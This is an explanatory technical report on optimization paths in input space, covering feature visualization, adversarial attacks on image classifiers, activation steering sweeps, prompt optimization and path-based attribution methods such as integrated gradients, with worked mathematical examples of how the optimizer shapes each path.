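# Optimization trajectories in input space as evidence about neural networks

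## What is an optimization path in input space?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. How it does this depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. After training, researchers can freeze the weights and change the input instead, a little at a time, until it produces a response they chose beforehand, such as strong firing in one neuron or a wrong answer from a classifier. An optimization path in input space is the resulting sequence of inputs, from first to last, along with the network's response to each. Some authors call it a trajectory.

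Each point on the path is an iterate, produced by one step of the optimizer (the algorithm that computes how to change the input). The last iterate is the endpoint. Most methods report only the endpoint and discard the earlier iterates, although they had to compute them to reach it. It is not obvious whether the discarded iterates hold information about the network that the endpoint lacks, partly because the path depends on the optimizer as well as the network.

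### The update rule

The target is the quantity that the optimizer increases or decreases. In the simplest case, it is the activation of a unit, which is the number the unit gives for a particular input. A unit can be a single neuron, a channel (the set of neurons in an image network that apply the same filter at every position in the picture), or a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) defines a neuron's activation as the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, before the neuron applies its nonlinear function, while other researchers use the function's output.

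The usual way to raise an activation is gradient ascent. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the basic step, which in slightly different notation is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \frac{\partial a(\theta, x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the input after $t$ steps. For an image, it is a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, and $a(\theta, x_t)$ is the unit's activation on that input. The fraction is the gradient, a list of the same length as the input. Each entry is the rate at which the activation would rise if that one pixel value increased slightly. The step size $\eta$ is a small positive number that the researcher chooses. The starting point $x_0$ is usually random noise or a real image.

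Training uses nearly the same formula, but it takes the gradient with respect to $\theta$, keeps the data fixed, and normally steps in the direction that reduces a measure of error.

A two-pixel example shows why a path can bend. Suppose the pixels are $p$ and $q$, and the unit's activation is their product $pq$, so the gradient is $(q, p)$. Gradient ascent starts at $(1, 0.5)$, where the activation is 0.5, and uses a step size of 0.1. The first step leads to $(1.05, 0.6)$ and an activation of 0.63, and the second to $(1.11, 0.705)$ and about 0.78. The two steps point in slightly different directions because the gradient changed between them. Under the definition of Erhan and colleagues, the activation of a neuron in a network's first layer is a linear function of the pixels, so the gradient is the same everywhere and plain gradient ascent follows a straight line. For neurons in later layers,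 paths can curve.

On its own, this rule lets the optimizer raise the activation by making pixel values ever more extreme, so Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after each step to the average overall magnitude of the images in their dataset. Another option is to subtract a penalty $R(x)$ from the activation and apply the rule to the difference. One common penalty, total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, so subtracting it favours smooth images. The optimizer stops when the activation nearly stops rising or passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps. Stopping after a set number of steps is common, and the endpoint of such a run may not be a maximum.

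### Logits, losses and coordinates

A classifier's final layer gives one number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

To find an image that a network classifies as a bee, one can raise either the bee logit or the bee probability. The two targets give different paths, because the probability also rises when the other logits fall. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a range of such targets, from one neuron at one position to an entire layer, and uses channels for most of its own images.

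A loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is close to zero for a confident right answer, 0.69 when the correct label has a probability of one half, and 4.6 when it has a probability of one in a hundred. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker changes the input to raise it.

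The parameterization is the set of coordinates in which the optimizer works. Pixels are the obvious coordinates for an image, but an image is also a sum of coarse and fine waves, and the optimizer can adjust the strengths of those waves (the Fourier coefficients) instead. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write the image as $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z)$, where $z$ holds the Fourier coefficients and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns them back into pixels, and apply the update to $z$. The choice matters because the steepest direction in one set of coordinates is generally not the steepest in another.

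Zhu and Cangelosi also randomly shift, resize or rotate the image before the network processes it, a common way to get cleaner pictures. At each step, the coefficients, the image they encode, and the altered copy the network processes could each count as the input, so anyone recording a path has to decide which to keep.

### Four kinds of path

Feature visualization means synthesizing an input that strongly activates a unit. In one run by Zhu and Cangelosi, the unit is the bee logit of MobileNet, a small image classifier. The optimizer starts from random Fourier coefficients, and over 1,000 steps the iterates change from noise to an image that strongly activates the bee logit.

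An adversarial attack usually begins with a real image that the network classifies correctly. The attacker looks for a change too small, or nearly too small, for a person to notice that makes the network give a wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues recount a well-known early case in which a network labels a slightly altered photograph of a school bus "ostrich". To keep the change small, the attacker fixes an allowed region around the original. Despite its name, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack of this type, repeatedly steps to raise the loss, and it returns the input to the allowed region whenever it leaves. An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong answer. Zhu and Cangelosi get the classifier ResNet50V2 to label an image of a ladybug as a monarch butterfly in 30 steps that raise the butterfly logit, without changing any pixel value by more than 0.01 on a scale from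 0 to 1.

A steering sweep takes place inside a language model. Such a model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. This running list is the residual stream. Steering adds a vector to it at a chosen layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the activation at that layer, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, build $v$ by averaging the activations over texts that express a concept, averaging them again over texts that do not, and subtracting the second average from the first. A sweep repeats the run at increasing values of $\alpha$. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, for instance, go from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with the strength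 measured relative to the size of each token's activation.

This counts as a path in input space, even though the user's text stays the same, because we can split the network in two at the steered layer. The earlier layers compute $h$ from the text, and the later layers compute the output from $h$, so $h is the input to the later layers in the way that pixels are the input to an image classifier. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes the operation as adding the vector to the input of a layer and then continuing the computation as normal. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise treats steering as a change to an activation that leaves the parameters fixed. However, while any grid of pixel values is a possible image, there may be no text that would produce the activation $h + \alpha v$.

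The sweep is a straight line only at the layer where the vector is added, and only for a fixed text. Later layers are nonlinear and bend it. Once the model starts generating text, runs at different strengths may produce different words, and from then on they process different texts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues avoid this divergence in part of their work by holding the text fixed and plotting the probability of the next token against $\alpha$.

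Prompt optimization changes the written instructions that a language model receives. Words do not vary continuously, so the optimizer often makes no use of a gradient and relies on trial and error. The method that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced works in rounds. In a typical round the program:

1. picks a prompt from a pool and runs it on a small batch of tasks;
2. gives a language model the prompt, the record of the run, the score and any written feedback, and asks for a revised prompt;
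3. tests the revision on the same batch, and adds it to the pool if it beats its parent;
4. scores each prompt that passes on a larger validation set.

When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran this optimizer on mathematics problems, starting from a one-line prompt that told the model to solve the problem and put the answer in a box. The prompts that reached full validation scored 0.859, 0.8675 and 0.9185, and the optimizer rejected two other proposals. The record of a run's prompts, scores and rejected candidates is a prompt trace. Any prompt in the pool can become a parent, so the full trace forms a family tree, and the path from the first prompt to the winner is one line of descent in that tree.

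Feature visualization, adversarial attacks and prompt optimization all produce searched paths, in which the optimizer chooses the direction of each step based on how the network responded to earlier inputs. A steering sweep and a gradual blend from one photograph to another are fixed paths, which the experimenter sets in advance. A researcher can run the eleven strengths of a sweep in any order, or in parallel, and plot the same curve, but must compute the first 499 iterates of a feature visualization before computing the 500th.

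### What a record of the path can hold

A gradient step takes one forward pass, which computes the network's response, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) estimate that a PGD attack with 20 to 100 steps takes roughly 40 to 200 times as much computation as an ordinary run of the network. Nearly everything one might want to record is already in the computer's memory at some point during those passes, so keeping it mostly requires storage. For a colour image 224 pixels square, 2,560 iterates at four bytes a number take up about 1.5 gigabytes, not counting gradients or internal activations.

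In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) writes the recorded path of an attack as $\{x^0, x^1, \dots, x^T\}$, where $x^0$ is the clean image and $T$ is the number of steps. Durgule contrasts recording the whole path with the usual practice of keeping only $x^T$. Few people would read such a sequence image by image, so researchers summarize it.

| Recorded at each step | Usual summaries |
|---|---|
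| The input | Number of steps, distance travelled, departure from a straight line |
| The target value | A loss curve or activation curve, plotted against the step number |
| The gradient | The angle, or its cosine, between one gradient and the next |
| The prediction | The step at which the label changes |
| Internal activations | The relative change in each layer from one step to the next |

Curvature is a loose term for how much a path turns. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) measure it by both the angle between gradients and the distance from a straight line. The cosine of the angle is 1 when two successive gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when the second partly reverses the first.

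In work on attacks, "steps to failure" is the number of attack steps before the predicted label first becomes wrong. Counting conventions differ. Durgule numbers the first update as step 0, so an image whose label becomes wrong at that update scores zero. For internal activations, Hou and colleagues use $\|a_t - a_{t-1}\| / \|a_t\|$, the size of the change in a layer's activations since the previous step, divided by their current size.

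Not every entry in the table applies to every path. A steering sweep needs no gradient, and it is naturally plotted against steering strength instead of step number. A prompt trace has no gradients or distances in the ordinary sense, but a person can read it, unlike a list of pixel changes.

### From preferred stimuli to finished pictures

The idea of studying a unit through the input that activates it most comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at a certain position and angle. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. The direct equivalent for an artificial network is to search a dataset for the images that activate a unit most.

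In June 2009 Erhan and colleagues, at the University of Montreal, pointed out that there was no need to stay within the dataset. They posed the search as an optimization problem over all images of a given overall magnitude $\rho$:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} a(\theta, x)$$

They called the technique activation maximization. They trained networks that were small by later standards on 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits and 12×12-pixel patches of natural images. For each unit, they ran gradient ascent from nine random starting images and kept the result with the highest activation. They proposed to characterize the unit by this optimum, or by the whole set of optima if different starts led to different ones. They used the intermediate steps only to reach an optimum.

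In larger image classifiers, plain gradient ascent on pixels tends to produce what looks like noise, even as the activation climbs. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that a search starting from a real photograph could end in an adversarial example. Much of the work over the next few years tried to steer the search towards images that people could recognize. In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced the total variation penalty, and Mordvintsev and colleagues shifted the image at random between steps. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added several more such constraints and came with an open-source tool that let others try the method on their own networks. A year later, *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* moved the search into a second network that had learned to generate realistic images. The optimizer adjusts the code that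 goes into this generator instead of changing the pixels directly.

The 2017 article by Olah and colleagues in the online journal Distill combined these approaches. They worked in Fourier coordinates with the colours decorrelated, applied random shifts, rotations and changes of scale at every step, and ran each optimization for 2,560 steps. The article's appendix shows visualizations of every channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. By then people judged a new method mainly by how clear and natural its final pictures were, even though each innovation since 2009 had also changed the path the optimization took to reach them. The article uses an image emerging from noise to explain how the technique works, but its evidence for what a channel responds to is the finished picture, often shown next to real images from the dataset. That picture is a single high point of a function defined over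 every possible image.

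## What can a path show that its endpoint cannot?

Someone who knows where a function peaks can conclude very little about its values elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues proved theorems about feature visualization based on this fact. The theorems concern only endpoints, so they show how much more information a path could add.

### What the extremes leave open

Here $f(x)$ is the target, such as a unit's activation on the input $x$, and both the pixel values and the activation are assumed to lie between 0 and 1. The theorems assume the best case for feature visualization, in which it finds the true maximum and minimum of $f$ and the user learns where both are and what value $f$ takes at each. The user may apply any rule to these four facts to predict $f$ at every other input. Geirhos and colleagues judge the rule by its largest error.

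A rule that always predicts the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem is that no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any function, some other function has the same extremes in the same places, and the rule's prediction for that other function is wrong by at least half the range at some input. This holds even if the user knows that $f$ is monotonic, piecewise affine (straight pieces joined together), or a neural network that fits some data distribution as well as possible.

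The proof uses only two functions of one variable. Suppose the minimum lies to the left of the maximum. One function stays at the minimum until halfway between them, then rises linearly to the maximum. The other starts rising immediately, reaches the maximum by the halfway point and stays there. A user who sees only the extremes cannot tell the functions apart and has to make the same prediction for both. But at the halfway point one function equals the minimum and the other equals the maximum, so any prediction is off by at least half the range for one of them. Both functions are monotonic and piecewise affine, and a small network can compute either.

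The user cannot even be sure of an easier question, whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. This holds even for convex functions, which can only curve upwards or stay straight. For the size of the error on convex functions, Geirhos and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a quarter of the range instead of half. For example, $x$ and $x^8$ are both convex on the interval from 0 to 1, with a minimum of 0 at 0 and a maximum of 1 at 1. At 0.7 they equal 0.7 and about 0.06, so any single prediction there is wrong by at least 0.32 for one of them.

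The exceptions are few:

- If $f$ is constant, or is a straight line in one variable, the extremes determine it completely.
- If the user knows a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast $f$ can change, and that limit barely allows the climb from minimum to maximum, then $f$ has little freedom in between. Once the limit allows twice the average slope of that climb, the half-range error returns.
- If $f$ is affine in two variables, the answer depends on which corners of the square hold the extremes. With the minimum at $(0,0)$ and the maximum at $(1,0)$, the user can recover $f$ exactly. With the minimum at $(0,1)$ and the maximum at $(1,0)$, both $x$ and $1-y$ fit, and at $(1,1)$ they equal 1 and 0.

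These worst-case results rule out a guarantee, but they don't establish how often training produces functions that would mislead a sensible user. In an experiment by Borowski and colleagues, which Geirhos and colleagues discuss, participants looked at visualizations for a unit and then picked which of two photographs activated it strongly. They did better than chance, although the experimenters had chosen one photograph with an extremely high activation and one with an extremely low activation. This is consistent with the theorems, since a person's way of reading the visualizations may happen to suit the unit, but nobody currently knows how to tell in advance whether it does.

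Finding more peaks would not solve the problem, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest local maxima and still behave very differently close to them, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. A path provides values and gradients at points that are not peaks.

### What the steps add, and what they miss

Two runs of gradient ascent can end at the same point after taking different paths. We can see this by running it on $x$ and $x^8$ again, starting each at 0.5 with a step size of 0.1 and stopping at 1. On $x$ the slope is 1 everywhere, so the optimizer reaches 1 in five equal steps. On $x^8$ the slope at 0.5 is only 0.06, and the optimizer needs 16 steps, covering more than half the distance in the last three.

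The starting point alone is enough to tell the two functions apart, though, because their values there are 0.5 and 0.004. Measuring $f$ once at 0.5, without running an optimizer, would have shown the same difference.

A path can also miss a large difference entirely. Take the family of functions

$$f_c(x, y) = x + c\,y^2$$

whose gradient is $(1, 2cy)$. Starting from $(0,0)$, the gradient is $(1,0)$ whatever the value of $c$, so the optimizer moves along the $x$ axis. It never leaves the axis, because $y$ remains 0 and the second component of the gradient remains 0 with it. For $c=0$ and $c=5$ the iterates, the values and the gradients are all the same. At $(0,1)$, however, the two functions equal 0 and 5. If both coordinates have to stay between 0 and 1, the two runs also end at the same place, $(1,0)$. That is a maximum for $c=0$, but for $c=5$ the maximum is 6, at $(1,1)$.

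A very small change in the starting point exposes the difference. From $(0, 0.01)$ with $c=5$ and a step size of 0.1, each step adds $0.1 \times 10y = y$ to $y$, so $y$ doubles until it reaches its limit of 1 on the seventh step, and the run ends at $(1,1)$. With $c=0$, $y$ stays at 0.01. The slope in the $y$ direction is zero along the axis in both cases, but it changes away from the axis only when $c=5$, and this affects a path that starts there. This is a reason to record several paths from nearby starting points instead of one.

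Starting a second path nearby helps reveal a difference between two functions only if the difference begins nearby. If the extra term were $5\max(0, y-0.5)^2$, it would affect neither the path from $(0,0)$ nor the path from $(0,0.01)$, since the term is zero until $y$ passes 0.5. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 coordinates, so a function could change in a great many directions without a given path coming near the change.

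The two-function argument applies to paths as well as to extremes. If a deterministic optimizer visits 2,560 images, any function that matches $f$ on and immediately around those images produces the same path, whatever its values elsewhere. If a Lipschitz constant $L$ for $f$ is known, $f(x)$ can differ from each recorded value $f(x_t)$ by at most $L$ times the distance from $x_t$ to $x$, so the record constrains the function near the path and constrains it less further away.

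### The same total along every path

One way to use the gradients on a path is to add them up. Let $\gamma(s)$ be the position on the path, with $s$ running from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. By the chain rule, the target changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{ds} f(\gamma(s)) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(s)) \, \frac{d\gamma_i}{ds}$$

Each term in the sum is the slope of $f$ in one coordinate multiplied by the speed at which the path moves in that coordinate. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

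$$f(\gamma(1)) - f(\gamma(0)) = \sum_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(s)) \, \frac{d\gamma_i}{ds} \, ds$$

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus for paths. A recorded path consists of separate steps, so the identity holds only approximately, with each step contributing the gradient times the displacement. In the previous section's two-pixel example, where the activation is $pq$, the gradient at $(1, 0.5)$ is $(0.5, 1)$ and the first step is a tenth of that. The predicted rise is 0.125, and the actual rise is 0.13. The gap grows with step size, which is why *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) caps the length of each step in its method.

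The left-hand side of the identity depends only on the two ends of the path, so the gradients along the path, summed over all coordinates, give no more information than evaluating $f$ at both ends. Any information specific to the path must be in how the total divides among the coordinates or in the order in which the contributions arrive.

The division does depend on the path. Take $f(x,y) = xy$ and go from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so that the total change is 1. On the straight line both coordinates equal $s$, the gradient is $(s,s)$, and each coordinate receives

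$$\int_0^1 s \, ds = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If $x$ moves from 0 to 1 before $y$ does, then $y$ is 0 while $x$ moves, so the slope in $x$ is 0 and the share of $x$ is 0. When $y$ moves, $x$ is already 1, so the slope in $y$ is 1 and $y$ gets the full share. Moving $y$ first reverses the result. Along the curve $y = x^2$, the share of $x$ is 1/3 and the share of $y$ is 2/3.

A path that overshoots can produce stranger attributions. Going from $(0,0)$ up to $(0,2)$, across to $(1,2)$ and down to $(1,1)$ attributes 2 to $x$ and −1 to $y$. An optimizer can easily overshoot and turn back like this. The function, start and end are the same in every case, so a statement like "$y$ was responsible for the whole increase" describes both the function and the route.

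### Choosing a path to assign credit

Feature attribution research asks how much each pixel or word contributed to a network's output. The gradient at the input can miss a contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from then on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ would get no credit even though it raised the output from 0 to 1. The gradients along the path from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$ do show the rise.

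Their method, integrated gradients, follows the straight line from a baseline $x'$, typically a black image, to the input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + s(x - x')\big) \, ds$$

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral. By the identity above, the credits add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. This report calls this kind of path fixed.

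Sundararajan and colleagues favor the straight line because it is the simplest path and because it preserves symmetry, meaning that two inputs receive the same credit if they play the same role in the function and have the same values at both ends. They argue that no other single-path method does this, but acknowledge that averages over several paths can, a point that *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) repeats. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$, the straight line gives all the credit to $x_1$, which is the smaller value all the way along. Averaging over both orders of changing the inputs gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

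Later work has questioned the uniqueness claim. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) re-examines it and gives rigorous proofs of completeness and symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) constructs a rule that follows the straight line except between one pair of endpoints and their mirror images, where the path turns a corner. This rule still satisfies a stronger version of the symmetry axiom. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts the straight line as the canonical choice but notes that each proof of its special status fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

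Even along a fixed path, the change in output at each step can be divided among the input coordinates in different ways. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) divides it using a set of weights. Integrated gradients roughly corresponds to weights proportional to the gradient, while another method uses the squared gradient. If the gradient is $(3,1)$ and both coordinates move equally, integrated gradients assigns 75% of the change to the first coordinate, and the other method assigns it 90%.

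Zhang and colleagues regard the dependence on the path as an ambiguity that must be resolved, and they do so by choosing the path that concentrates credit on as few features as possible. For example, they prefer credits of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. This rule produces cleaner pictures, but it is based on a preference about how explanations should look rather than on anything in the network. For $xy$, it excludes the even split but doesn't determine whether $x$ or $y$ should get all the credit.

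*IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) tests more directly whether an optimizer's own path assigns credit better than a straight line between the same two points. The method starts from the image to explain and repeatedly changes it so that the network's internal representation of it moves closer to that of a reference image from another class. The endpoint serves as the baseline, and the iterates serve as the path. Zhuo and Ge tested the baseline and the path separately on a classifier of wafer maps, which are diagrams of the defects on silicon wafers, and compared the credited areas with areas that experts had marked.

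| Baseline | Path | Agreement with experts (AUC) | Credit on marked area | Confidence as top pixels return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Straight line | 0.732 | 0.342 | 0.829 |
| Endpoint of the search | Straight line | 0.845 | 0.510 | 0.842 |
| Endpoint of the search | Smallest gradients first | 0.781 | 0.472 | 0.819 |
| Endpoint of the search | The search's own path | 0.849 | 0.551 | 0.898 |

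Higher is better in all three columns. Replacing the black image with the endpoint of the search raises agreement with the experts by 0.113, and following the search's path instead of a straight line adds only 0.004. On the last measure, the path adds more than the endpoint, 0.056 compared with 0.013. So the intermediate steps do help here, though how much depends heavily on the measure. They also take more computation, because each point on the searched path needs one gradient to choose the next step and another to assign credit, while a point on a straight line needs only the second.

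Elsewhere, searched paths have done worse than some fixed ones. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed path that introduces the broad structure of an image before its fine detail. Kim and colleagues scored it against nine other methods by restoring or removing pixels in order of credit and tracking the classifier's confidence. On ImageNet photographs with the ResNet18 classifier, the straight line scores 0.159, a path of gradual deblurring 0.312, and their own path 0.342. Zhuo and Ge's search scores 0.182, and a search that begins from adversarial examples scores 0.164. Two methods that search only over which pixels to change next score 0.251 and 0.288. These differences may not come from the paths alone, because the methods also use different baselines, and the adversarial search used 15 iterations where most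 of the others used 200 steps. Still, there is no sign that a path is more informative simply because an optimizer chose it. Kim and colleagues also say that the mathematical argument for their path does not show whether its credits are faithful to the network, and that the same is true of the straight line.

### A path as a set of queries

Adding up the gradients along a path discards most of the information in them. For example, $x$ and $3x - 2x^2$ both go from 0 at a baseline of $x = 0$ to 1 at an input of $x = 1$, so both give $x$ a credit of 1. But the gradient of the first function is 1 along the whole path, while the gradient of the second falls from 3 to −1. A small increase in $x$ at the input therefore raises the first output and lowers the second, which can't be seen from the average gradient because it is 1 for both functions.

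Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods that are complete and also linear, meaning that if the function is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's credit depends only on its own part. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that averages over subsets of features, both qualify. Under mild conditions that ordinary networks meet, a user who sees only the credits cannot be sure of predicting better than random guessing how the output responds to small changes in a feature of the input. In experiments on eight datasets, with ten networks trained on each, both methods performed close to random guessing on almost every task.

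Their remedy is to evaluate the network directly, many times, at inputs chosen for the question. Suppose we want to know whether changing one feature by up to $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and we know that the function has Lipschitz constant $L$. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a test with $n$ evaluations at random points never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability at least

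$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five evaluations give a detection rate of 92 per cent. The number of evaluations needed rises steeply when features can act together. For ten features at once, a detection rate above 90 per cent takes an estimated total of roughly 20,000 evaluations.

An optimization path is also a set of evaluations, at inputs the optimizer chose to raise the target. Comparing a path of 2,560 iterates with its endpoint alone is therefore unfair, because 2,560 measurements would usually be more informative than one, however the inputs were chosen. A fair comparison would give another procedure the same number of forward and backward passes and test which set of evaluations better predicts the network's behaviour on inputs that neither procedure has used.

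For example, the run on $x^8$ left 17 points, counting the start, and ten of them lie between 0.5 and 0.6, where the function is almost flat. Linear interpolation between these points gives 0.52 at 0.9, where the true value is 0.43. With 17 evenly spaced points, it gives 0.44. At 0.7, the two sets of points give about equally accurate estimates.

An evenly spaced grid is infeasible with 150,528 coordinates, and random images may never excite a unit strongly. Gradient ascent can reach inputs that do, and it records the route there. The most relevant comparisons are therefore with other uses of the same number of gradient evaluations: ten runs of 256 steps from different starting points, a straight line from the starting noise to the finished picture, small changes around the endpoint, or 2,560 photographs from the dataset. In the $x + cy^2$ example, two ten-step runs from $(0,0)$ and $(0,0.01)$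 distinguish $c=0$ from $c=5$, while a single run from $(0,0)$ cannot, however long it is.

How much a path needs to show also depends on why the optimizer was run. If a researcher has already computed 2,560 gradients to obtain a picture, keeping the path takes little more than extra storage, so the path only has to add something to the picture. Someone who runs the optimizer mainly to study the path has to show that the same computation would not have been more useful elsewhere.

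## How much of a path comes from the optimizer rather than the model?

The same network, unit and starting image can produce many different paths, depending on the step size, update rule and coordinates the researcher chooses. A function of two variables is enough to show what each choice does.

### One function, many paths

Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(10x_1^2 + x_2^2\right)$$

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = -5x_1^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2^2$ has its maximum of 0 at the origin, and its gradient is $(-10x_1, -x_2)$. With step size $\eta$, each step of gradient ascent multiplies $x_1$ by $1-10\eta$ and $x_2$ by $1-\eta$. Starting from $(1,1)$ with $\eta = 0.05$, $x_1$ halves at each step while $x_2$ shrinks by only 5 per cent, so the next three iterates are approximately $(0.5, 0.95)$, $(0.25, 0.90)$ and $(0.125, 0.86)$. The path first heads almost directly for the $x_2$ axis, then bends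 and moves slowly along it towards the maximum.

Other step sizes give other shapes:

| Step size | $x_1$ is multiplied by | Path from $(1,1)$ | Cosine between the first two gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | Smooth bend | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | 0 | One jump to the $x_2$ axis, then straight along it | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | Zigzag across the $x_2$ axis | −0.96 |
| 0.2 | −1 | $x_1$ alternates between 1 and −1 forever | −0.98 |

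The first three runs converge to the same maximum. The cosine between successive gradients goes from nearly 1 to nearly −1 although the function never changes. Very small steps remove this effect because the path then approaches the curve $x_1 = x_2^{10}$, but they take more computation. Multiplying $f$ by three has the same effect as tripling the step size, so one unit can give a more jagged path than another just because its activations are larger.

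Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. With a fraction of 0.9 and a step size of 0.05, $x_1$ goes from 1 to 0.5, −0.2, −0.73 and −0.84 before it turns back, whereas plain gradient ascent at this step size never crosses zero. *Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017) recounts the usual comparison with a heavy ball rolling downhill, whose inertia dampens oscillations and carries it through narrow valleys and over small humps. *Visualizing Deep Network Training Trajectories with PCA* (Lorch, 2016) plotted how a network's weights moved during training, and found jagged paths at low momentum and sweeping arcs at high momentum. The pictures in *Feature Visualization* were made with Adam, an optimizer that combines momentum with a separate scaling for each coordinate.

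Projected gradient descent usually keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so every pixel changes by the same amount. From $(1,1)$, this rule goes straight to the origin in 20 steps of 0.05. From $(1, 0.5)$, it moves diagonally to $(0.5, 0)$ and then turns toward the origin. Replacing the coefficients 10 and 1 with any other positive numbers would leave both paths the same, so the paths don't show how steep the function is in either direction.

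Projection can also add corners to a path. Suppose neither coordinate may move more than 0.3 from its starting value. Plain gradient ascent from $(1,1)$ then reaches the boundary at $x_1 = 0.7$ on the first step and moves along it until $x_2$ also reaches 0.7, on the seventh. The turn at the boundary reflects the size of the allowed region. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the input after each step, which keeps the iterates on a sphere, where no path can be straight.

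A regularization penalty changes the function that the optimizer climbs. Subtracting $4.5x_2^2$ from $f$ gives $-5(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, and the bent path becomes a straight line. A penalty usually moves the maximum too, but this one doesn't because it is smallest at the origin, where $f$ is largest.

Random transformations make a path rough even when the function is smooth. If we shift $x_1$ by 0.1 in a random direction before computing each gradient, $x_1$ keeps jumping around within 0.1 of zero. *Feature Visualization* uses random shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees, so two runs from identical noise will follow different paths unless they also use the same random draws.

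### The same function in other coordinates

Now rescale the first coordinate by defining $u_1 = \sqrt{10}\,x_1$. The function becomes

$$f = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(u_1^2 + x_2^2\right)$$

and its gradient, $(-u_1, -x_2)$, points directly at the maximum from everywhere. With a step size of 0.05, both coordinates shrink by 5 per cent per step. If we convert the iterates back to $x_1$ and $x_2$, they lie on the straight diagonal from $(1,1)$ to the origin. Every point has the same value of $f$ as before, and the run approaches the same maximum, but the bend has gone. Curvature is therefore not a property of the function alone. The record of target values changes as well: after one step $f$ is −1.70 in the original coordinates and −4.96 in the rescaled ones.

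More generally, suppose the optimizer adjusts $z$ and the input is $x = Az$ for some invertible matrix $A$. By the chain rule, one step moves the input by

$$\Delta x = \eta \, A A^{\top} \nabla f(x)$$

In the example, $AA^{\top}$ multiplies the first entry of the gradient by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged. With a suitable $A$, the steepest direction can be any direction less than 90 degrees from the pixel gradient. The direction of one small step, on its own, therefore shows little more than that the target increases in that direction.

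Comparing two units with the same optimizer does not cancel out the optimizer's effect, because the result can reverse when the coordinates change. Let $h = -\frac{1}{2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$. In the original coordinates, the path on $f$ bends and the path on $h$ is straight. Rescaling the coordinates straightens the path on $f$ and bends the path on $h$. Unit A can therefore have a more curved path than unit B in pixels but not in Fourier coefficients.

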